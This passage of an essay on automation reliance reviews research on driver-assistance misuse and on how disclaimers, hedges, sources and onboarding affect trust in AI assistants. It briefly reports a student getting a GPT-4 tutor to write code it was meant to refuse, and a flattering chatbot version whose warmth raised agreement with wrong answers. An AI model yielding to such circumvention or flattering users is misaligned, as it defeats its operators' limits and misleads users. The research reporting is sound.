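The survey also left out people who had the technology but never or almost never used it. Its percentages therefore describe people who had kept using their systems, not all owners.

### Not knowing the limit, or knowing it and taking the risk

The Boston footage shows what drivers did, but not whether they were unaware of the limit, had stopped believing it, or knew it and took the risk anyway.

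Beggiato and Krems could separate belief from behaviour because they measured both in the same people. As a limit faded from drivers' mental models, the drivers also became less alert to it, which suggests that their beliefs had changed rather than that they had become more willing to take risks. The Volvo test-track crashes also seem to have come from mistaken beliefs. Nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle said they had expected the car to act, and few people would knowingly accept a collision they could avoid by steering.

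The owner survey contains a partial answer for everyday misuse, because Mueller and colleagues asked which activities people did while using the system and also which they considered safe. Subtracting one figure from the other gives the smallest possible share who did something without considering it safe. These are the results for Autopilot users with the system on:

| Activity | Do it at least sometimes | Consider it safe | Minimum who do it without considering it safe |
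|---|---|---|---|
| Talking on a handheld phone | 55% | 38% | 17% |
| Texting | 44% | 32% | 12% |
| Taking both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 40% | 29% | 11% |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds | 44% | 36% | 8% |

So at least 12% of Autopilot users texted with the system on even though they did not consider it safe. The true share could be higher, since some who considered it safe may not have texted.

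With the automation off, 18% of Autopilot users texted at least sometimes and only 3% considered it safe, so at least 15% were knowingly taking a risk. Switching the system on did not raise that minimum, but it raised the share who considered texting safe from 3% to 32%. Among Super Cruise users, that share rose from 2% to 60%, more than the 49% who texted. Many drivers take risks knowingly, but the automation seems mainly to have led more drivers to believe that texting was safe.

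Drivers can hold that belief even after direct correction. Ninety percent of Super Cruise users had received at least one alert to return their eyes to the road or their hands to the wheel, yet most of the group still considered texting safe. They almost certainly knew that the system required their attention, so they probably thought the alerts were overcautious.

Other drivers know the limits well. Some learn the timing of the reminders to get around them, and a few of the owners Mueller and colleagues surveyed had fooled the sensors, for instance by strapping a water bottle to the wheel. *I use it too liberally*, by Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, studied drivers' reflections on their own use of partial automation, and its title suggests that the speaker knew the rules.

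Knowing a system's faults can even make a driver more confident. A London School of Economics blog describes two groups of Autopilot drivers who agreed that the technology was imperfect and had experienced similar problems with it. One group learned how the car behaved in different situations, planned their responses, and came to trust it as much as before or more. The other group stayed wary and was less sure when the car might behave unexpectedly, but kept using it.

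## Whether disclaimers and stated uncertainty change reliance on AI assistants

Some Autopilot drivers learned how the system failed and planned around it. Users of AI assistants usually have less information to plan with, because the notices they see warn that some answers will be wrong without identifying which ones.

### Three kinds of notice

Companies can warn users of AI assistants in three ways. A fixed notice near the text box stays the same whatever the user asks. A caution inside the answer may remind the user to verify the information or state that the assistant is not a doctor. A hedge expresses uncertainty about a particular answer or claim, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems that the two drugs are safe together".

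A standing disclaimer appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot help users tell them apart. A caution added to only some answers could help if the assistant added it mainly to those likely to be wrong. However, *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, a small test using ten fictional cases, found almost no correlation between the share of DeepSeek R1's answers that contained a disclaimer and the share that were potentially harmful. A hedge can be the most informative of the three, provided that the assistant hedges more often when it is wrong.

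### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Notices are meant to reduce overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, contrast overreliance with underreliance, which means rejecting help that was right. A notice can reduce overreliance by making people reject more help of any kind, right or wrong.

Suppose a user sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones (the numbers are invented). Without a notice, the user accepts 80 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. With a notice, those numbers fall to 60 and 45. The company could truthfully report that its notice cut overreliance by a quarter, but the user also accepts a quarter fewer right answers and is no better at telling right from wrong ones. The number of correct decisions falls from 120 (80 right answers accepted and 40 wrong ones rejected)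 to 115 (60 accepted and 55 rejected).

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measure both errors: rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice. Participants answer a question alone, see the assistant's advice and then answer again. The researchers count only cases where the advice differs from the participant's first answer, since people who already agree have no decision to make. They then divide the share of right advice that participants accept by the share of wrong advice they accept. A ratio of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher ratio means they are more selective. In the invented example, the ratio is 1.33 both with and without the notice.

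The ratio of right advice accepted to wrong advice accepted can mislead on its own. Someone who accepts 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice scores 2, which looks excellent, but they reject 90% of the right advice. Studies have to report both rates alongside the ratio.

### A caution added to every answer

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, describes an experiment with 199 students on a database course at a Canadian university in spring 2024. The students did an assignment with access to a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Before opening the tutor, each student read either its full instructions, a short summary of its goals and restrictions, or an unrelated text. For some students in each group, the tutor ended its answers with a caution to verify them. Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

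The tutor did poorly on this question because it tended to agree when students asked whether an option other than "None of these" was correct. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers, while their confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the caution lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who did not see it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .06).

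Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a simple way to reduce overreliance, but their trial is weak support for this. The tutor's help lowered marks on average, so students did better by ignoring it, and a caution that made them ignore good advice as well as bad would have produced the same result. Students who saw the caution wrote longer messages to the tutor (26 words on average, against 22), which is one hint that they questioned it more closely.

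Reading about the tutor beforehand did not significantly change students' marks, but it raised their expectations of how helpful the tutor would be. Those expectations then fell further than those of students who had read the unrelated text. Listing the restrictions may also have tempted some students to test them. One student who had read the full instructions reported getting the tutor to write code, which it was supposed to refuse.

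The later comparison by Bo and colleagues could separate the two kinds of error, because the advice was right half the time on its logic questions. They recruited 400 people online and kept 397. Each answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two photographed jars. The advice came from GPT-4o. One group saw it unaltered and another saw it with a caution that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability when generating them. A fourth group saw an argument for the answer but had to work out the answer itself. These are the results for the logic questions:

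| Advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a caution | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting made people more suspicious of wrong advice, as did leaving out the answer, but both appeared to reduce acceptance of right advice too. Only the caution made people both more suspicious of wrong advice and more likely to accept right advice, and only its ratio of these two rates differed significantly from that of unaltered advice (p = .04).

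That is the best result for a disclaimer in these experiments, but the evidence for it is weak. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 decisions or fewer. Bo and colleagues ran 12 tests on the ratio, testing each of three interventions on the logic questions and on three ways of scoring the jars, and only this one gave a p-value below .05. If none of the interventions had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 46% chance of at least one p-value below .05 (1 − 0.95¹²). The caution did not significantly change how many questions people ended up getting right.

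The caution did not improve judgment on the jars either. The researchers counted people as accepting advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. By that measure, people who saw the caution accepted less bad advice (53%, against 61% without it) but also less good advice (74%, against 80%). This is close to the invented example, in which the notice lowers acceptance of both.

Highlighting may have failed because it reflected the probability of the words rather than the accuracy of the claims. A model can split its probability between two synonyms while getting the fact right, or assign high probability to a false number. People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than did people who saw the same advice without highlighting.

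### Hedges on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory, and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The assistant never hedged for some of these participants, while for others it hedged half of its answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

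First-person hedges reduced agreement with the assistant from 81% to 75% and raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without the assistant were 74% accurate, so the first-person hedges roughly offset the harm from an assistant that was wrong half the time.

An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues separates the questions the assistant got right from those it got wrong. Because each question had only two possible answers, their accuracy figures also give the share of people whose final answer matched the assistant's:

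| What people saw | Matched the assistant when it was right | Matched it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| An assistant that never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| General group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| General group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

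Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so people could not use them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges could still help by prompting people to look elsewhere, where they could find out which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Having an assistant changed how often people searched the internet much more than any hedge did. People without the assistant searched on 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people whose assistant never hedged. When the assistant was wrong, nearly half of the final answers from people who saw a first-person hedge still matched its answer, compared with about a third from people who had never seen its answers.

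People who saw first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the assistant again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for people who saw none. By contrast, drivers who had read about the problems of adaptive cruise control in advance came to trust it more as they used it. Those drivers had learned of specific problems that then occurred as described, whereas the hedges appeared at random and gave people no pattern to learn.

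### When hedging does more harm than good

Kim and colleagues took their assistant's answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose questions so that half the answers were wrong. Current assistants are right far more often. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) looked for questions that earlier models with web search had failed. Newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

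Whether hedging helps depends on how accurate the assistant is. In the table, a first-person hedge lowered agreement with right answers by 3.0 percentage points and with wrong answers by 8.4. At those rates, if an assistant that is right 95% of the time hedged 1,000 answers, users would reject about 29 more right answers (3.0% of 950) and accept about 4 fewer wrong ones (8.4% of 50). Hedging every answer would improve users' overall accuracy only if the assistant were right less than about 74% of the time, or about 57% for general hedges.

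This is a rough calculation from exploratory data, and people might respond differently to an assistant that was usually right. It also counts every mistake equally, though accepting a wrong answer about a drug interaction could be far worse than rejecting a right one, which may lose the user only the time it takes to check. Still, it is clear enough that as assistants improve, a warning on every answer becomes harder to justify, and it matters more that hedges appear on the answers that are wrong.

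### What people report and what they do

Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is easier than measuring their decisions, but much less informative. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people, who read short paragraphs of advice about finance, health or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one at the top, in small type at the end or in bold at the end. After each paragraph, people rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly).

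Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 on average even when there was no disclaimer. When there was one, the averages ranged from 3.23 to 3.40, and its placement had no statistically significant effect. Participants who saw no disclaimer may have chosen the middle of the scale because the question assumed that one existed, or they may have been thinking of one from an earlier screen. Either way, most of the score was unrelated to the disclaimer shown. Without the comparison group, a researcher could have taken 3.40 as evidence of a moderate influence.

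Todkar also suggests that people overlook banners on AI content out of habit. The evidence is that average scores were nearly the same with a banner (3.11) and with no disclaimer (3.12), but the same scale had also failed to detect whether a disclaimer was present.

In their medical experiment, Kim and colleagues found a similar gap between what people said they did and what they actually did. Participants said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35% of their answers. Some had apparently read the link titles and counted that as reading the source.

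### Checking with a search engine at hand

Notices often tell people to check the answer, and assistants now make that easier by searching the web and linking to sources. Yazan and colleagues tested whether easy checking is enough. They gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each, a chatbot that answered half the questions wrong, and a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports.

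Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". The experiment had no disclaimer, but the split suggests that a general reminder to check would have limited effect, because some people already check everything and others would have to break an established habit of not checking.

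Checking also helped less than the advice to check implies. Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy. The researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict, and they think people often stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. Checking might have helped more with easier questions.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend doing so. But their analysis also found that a given person was no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual, so the difference may come from the kind of people who use several tools rather than from the tools.

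Half the experiment's conditions used a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When the answer was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one, though the effect on accuracy was not significant. A friendly tone can therefore work against any caution a notice produces.

Sources attached to the answer look more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions and answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, with or without explanations and clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which is what a disclaimer is meant to do. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself,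 but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

### Whether people stop noticing

Habituation is the fading of attention to a warning that people see repeatedly. It is a serious concern for AI assistants because users see the same disclaimer so often. Someone who reads ten answers a day, each with the disclaimer below it, sees it 3,650 times a year.

None of these experiments measured habituation. Each person saw the caution four times in the comparison by Bo and colleagues, and each person in Kim and colleagues' hedging groups saw four hedges. The classroom trial covered a single assignment. Because the notices were still new to participants, these results probably overstate how much such notices affect regular users.

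Bo and colleagues expect the effect of a fixed disclaimer to wear off, and suggest varying its wording or showing it only when errors are more likely. Varied wording may keep people looking at the notice, but it does not help with users who still read the notice and no longer believe it. They would have good reason to doubt it, because if an assistant is right 95% of the time, a disclaimer on every answer accompanies a right answer 19 times out of 20. Drivers similarly learn to discount stated limits they never encounter. A notice can stay credible only if it is more likely to appear with wrong answers than with right ones.

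### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

Medical disclaimers became much less common in AI models' answers between 2022 and 2025. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released in those years, three times each. They counted explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

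The starting point is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included a disclaimer in 81% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about drug safety and interactions, a category that would include a question about taking sildenafil with nitrates. Even when disclaimers were most common, they were nearly absent from answers where a specific limit could matter most.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure does not fit the rest of their data. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. A simple average across the four models from 2025 is about 10%, which would still be a decline, but a much smaller one.

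Counts also depend heavily on how a disclaimer is defined. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 replies indicated that the patient should consult a professional. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its responses, whereas Sharma and colleagues found none when the November 2024 version of GPT-4o responded to mammograms.

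The models in these counts are all more than a year old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But they suggest that by 2025 models had largely stopped describing their own status while still telling people to see a doctor. The advice to see a doctor is probably more useful to most users because it tells them what to do, as does the label "Use only on your skin" when it replaces "For external use only".

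A recommendation to see a professional is less informative when it appears in almost every answer. Reis and colleagues judged that online advice was a sufficient first step for about a third of the questions, yet three of the four models usually recommended a professional for those too. However, all four models were more likely to urge immediate care when the symptoms were more serious, and patients can act on that difference.

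Nobody outside the companies knows for certain why the disclaimers disappeared. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks companies may be trying to win trust and increase usage. Sharma and colleagues found that models with fewer disclaimers were also more accurate at interpreting images, so developers may have decided that disclaimers were less necessary. But disclaimers declined and accuracy improved over the same period, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other.

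Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. The experiments give little support for including a disclaimer in every answer. They give more support for adapting disclaimers to the case, if the adaptation also reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

After deaths by suicide among chatbot users, states including New York and California adopted rules requiring chatbots to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The reasoning is that people who remember this will be less likely to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

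In an opinion paper summarised by UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute that such reminders weaken users' attachment to chatbots. They point to several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew their companion was not human and became strongly attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. Reminding them that it is not human could therefore make them more attached.

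The researchers also argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot can cause harm. Someone who feels isolated may feel more alone when told that their one source of support is not a person. The researchers warn that, in extreme cases, a reminder could encourage thoughts of suicide as a way to join the chatbot.

A defender of the rules could reply that not every user is an informed adult who has chosen a companion. Children and people who are confused or very unwell may lose track of the fact that they are talking to an AI, and a reminder would tell them. This argument supports reminders for people who are likely to be mistaken more than it supports repeating the message to everyone, since most of the users the critics describe already understand it.

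The critics' evidence is also limited. Studies of people who are already attached cannot show whether reminders from the first conversation would have prevented some attachments, and the warning about suicide rests on a plausible mechanism and a single final message from a young person. The measure of reliance used for factual answers does not work for companionship, which has no correct answers to check against. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare similar users with and without reminders and track their loneliness, distress and dependence over time. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not reject all reminders, and want research on when a chatbot should give one and when it should not, for instance during an emotionally intense conversation.

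## Why the limits of an AI assistant are hard to learn

Ford could have stated its cruise control limit in one sentence, because the limit is a speed and drivers can see their speed. Some of an AI assistant's limits are just as easy to state. An assistant without web access, for instance, cannot know this morning's news. But many of its errors follow no simple rule that a company could state, so users have to learn from experience which questions to worry about. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) mentions that earlier versions of ChatGPT passed a business school course but miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

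### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "error boundary" for the line between what a system gets right and what it gets wrong. They define it as a function f of an input x and the system's output h(x), which returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" otherwise. The user's mental model is another function, m, which returns "true" for the inputs on which the user trusts the system. Overreliance occurs where m is true and f is false, and underreliance where m is false and f is true. The user may also see fewer features of the input than the system does, in which case no amount of practice will make m match f.

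Bansal and colleagues built an online game to find out which boundaries people can learn. Players judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also press a button to get the right answer, which earned nothing. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

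Players earned more when one simple rule described Marvin's errors, such as "wrong on red squares", than when the rule had two parts, such as "wrong on red squares and on small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules. Even a simple rule could take a long time to learn. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then found that it also failed on small blue ones, and played well only after about 45 rounds.

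The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin was wrong 85% or 70% of the time in cases the rule covered and always right in other cases, more players made the best choice as the game went on. When Marvin was wrong 85% of the time in cases the rule covered and 15% of the time in other cases, the share making the best choice stayed close to half. Each version had only 25 players. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, so ordinary people may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

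The game's payoffs show how much users gain when they can learn where an assistant fails. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. Assistant A is wrong on every question that involves a table of figures and right on everything else. Assistant B's ten errors follow no pattern.

- A user who has learned A's rule accepts the 90 right answers and looks up the other ten, earning 90 × 4 = 360 cents.
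- The best a user of B can do is accept everything, earning 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents.

Assistant B would have to be right 98% of the time to earn its user as much as assistant A does at 90%. If both were right 80% of the time, A would still earn 320 cents and B would earn nothing.

People who know the rule behind an AI's failures can sometimes change the conditions that cause them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers had planted faults in the AI players. One AI stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. People who knew this could lure the enemy out of that corner. The paper suggests that a simpler, less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one that is harder to predict. That seems right for a game, but companies market general assistants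 on the range of things they can do, and a wider range makes it less likely that an assistant's limits follow a simple rule.

### Generalising from a few answers

Nobody can test an assistant on everything, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this across 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise it. When they did, their revisions followed patterns that a small language model could predict.

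Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to explain how a better model can give worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. The first model's user soon sees that it is good only for arithmetic and asks it nothing else, so every answer is right. The second model's user sees it solve advanced problems and trusts it with all mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers are wrong, even though the second model is at least as good as the first at everything.

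To test whether this happens with real models, they scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. For each question the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's estimated belief that it would be right, and α sets how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. Setting α to 1 represents someone who uses the model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it, and setting it to 99 represents someone who demands 99%. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at 99% (0.379). Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the lowest score at 50% and the highest at 99% (0.392).

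The reversal is real but small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. The scores imply that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61% on its own failures. Vafa and colleagues also divide each score by the highest one possible, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for failing less often. The result therefore shows that people were no better at anticipating the failures of a strong model than those of a weak one, not that GPT-4's users would come to more harm. The beliefs used to calculate the scores are also a small model's predictions.

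Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that one explanation is human projection, the assumption that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They used 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how many people got the problem wrong. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's results.

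In a follow-up experiment, 117 people made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI. But 34% of participants ended up giving the AI every problem when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when it was presented as a plain "black box". A chatbot's human manner may therefore make its limits harder to learn, even for people who get immediate feedback.

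### Judging an answer by its wording

Users can also judge each answer as it comes. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these are a fair guide to whether an answer is right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's confidence users can pick up from that text. The 301 participants saw answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

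For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% right. A more accurate model would deserve more of that trust, but its users might be no better at spotting the wrong answers.

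People also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and least in a single sentence stating the answer, but the longer text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose answers include "I am not sure" when its internal confidence is low. They did this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the confidence. Participants judged the reliability of these answers clearly more accurately, which supports the case for hedging when an answer is more likely to be wrong. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it.

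### What users believe about assistants

General-purpose models can create what Ibrahim and colleagues call an illusion of universal competence, which hides their weaknesses in particular fields. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported a similar pattern in experiments on earlier AI agents. People overestimated the agents compared with themselves and expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against it.

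According to *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people also commonly decide that a model either can or cannot do something. If the assistant succeeds at a task 80% of the time, both conclusions are wrong. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research in which people assumed that a model's code was correct even after hearing that it might contain bugs.

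Users tend to think they can spot an AI assistant's errors. Most of the people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One relied partly on phrasing: "I feel like that was a weird way to say it." But results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that wording is a poor guide to accuracy. Interviews can't test whether users spot errors, because people can't report errors they didn't notice.

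People can underestimate assistants too. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some failed answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot. Some parents saw understandable failures, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others saw stranger ones, like answering that question with advice on baby food. A separate group of parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Of those who saw the stranger failures, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot rather than to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the rest. Most of Dewey's answers are highly useful, so the stranger failures led some parents to turn down a useful tool.

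Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar result but did not find it. They had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the easiest or the hardest. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids were 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly, as they could here.

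In this kind of auction, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth, so a bid for a 50-cent prize implies an expected success rate. People who had just watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid 27 cents on average, which implies 54%. Those who had watched it fail half the time bid 21 cents, which implies 42%. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and some may have doubted their own skill or disliked the risk. Still, a 40-point difference in the success rates they saw produced only a 12-point difference in the rates they seemed to expect.

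### Teaching people where an assistant fails

Onboarding means training people in a system's strengths and weaknesses before they rely on it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), by Mozannar and colleagues, automates most of the process. An algorithm finds groups of similar inputs where people should rely either on the AI or on themselves, and a language model describes each group. In each lesson, the user tries an example, learns whether they and the AI were right, and reads the description of that example's group. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

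Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that lessons about an AI's errors improved people's accuracy at classifying images with an AI's help, but not at answering exam questions with GPT-3.5. They found that the automatic descriptions of where the AI fails often missed known weak areas. They also thought accuracy was the wrong measure, because a user may correctly distrust the AI on a question and still be unable to answer it.

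Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, before and after teaching. Eighteen of the 20 people got better at anticipating its failures, but results varied greatly by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. People seem to have applied what they were taught to questions it did not fit, much as buyers of non-prescription drugs can understand a label and still misjudge whether it applies to them.

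The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They saw the same questions twice, and the study had no untaught comparison group. The researchers had first tried recruiting online, but trusted only two of six people in a pilot to have understood the task. The result is encouraging about what can be taught, but we can infer little from it about how ordinary users would do.

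As models improve, fewer of their errors may follow patterns that users can be taught. Stringham and colleagues looked for school mathematics skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who knew about that one weakness would still have no warning of about 89% of GPT-4o's errors. The study excluded one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier, although it would have been the easiest limit to teach. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends short descriptions limited to the most common or serious behaviours. These are easier to remember but leave out more of the scattered errors.

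General information about what a language model is may help a little. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people videos under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who watched the machine version became less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. However, many errors, unlike self-contradictions, are not visible in the text.

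### Whether published documentation reaches users

AI developers describe many of their models' weaknesses in model cards, documents that set out how a model was trained, what it is for and how well it performs. But ordinary users can open a chat window without seeing one. Many patients don't read the inserts packed with their medicines, and model cards are easier to miss because they don't come with the product. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* mentions interviews in which even software developers had learned what their tools could do partly from other users. Model cards probably reach few ordinary users directly, though this is an inference from other products, not a count of readers.

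Mozannar and colleagues adapted the model card for their lessons, but even a diligent reader might struggle to use it. Their card described an AI that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs. The AI was right 78% of the time on average, but 90% of the time when there were more than five lights and only 62% when there were one to four. To use those figures, a reader has to know how many lights are in the picture, which is close to what they are asking the AI.

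### When the model changes

What users learn about a model can become outdated when the company replaces it, so even a more accurate model can leave them worse off until they learn its new limits. Suppose an update to assistant A cuts its errors from ten to five. It now answers every table question correctly but fails on five questions it used to get right. A user who still follows the old rule looks up the ten table questions unnecessarily and accepts the five wrong answers, earning 85 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 260 cents, down from 360.

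*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should keep a system's updates compatible with what its users expect. Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right, which in this example is 85 out of 90, or 94%. They recommend training new models to avoid new errors where users have learned to trust the old one. This is practical for a system that advises doctors on one decision, but much harder for a general assistant, whose users have each learned to trust it with different things.

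Outdated lessons can also make people too cautious. Stringham and colleagues found five weak skills in GPT-3.5, but at least four of them no longer met the threshold for weakness in GPT-4o. Someone who had learned to avoid all five would have been turning down mostly good help. One participant in *Behavior Latticing* (2026) liked the actions an AI agent proposed but doubted, from past experience, that it could carry them out. Whether she was right depends on how much the models had changed since then, which users can't easily know.

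## Restricting where and when driver assistance works

Many of a car's operating limits, unlike most of an AI assistant's errors, follow a rule simple enough to program. For example, software can check whether the road is on the map and whether the car is travelling above 80 mph. When software enforces such a limit, the driver doesn't have to read, understand, remember or believe it. The maker still has to identify the limit, and the car has to detect when it has reached it.

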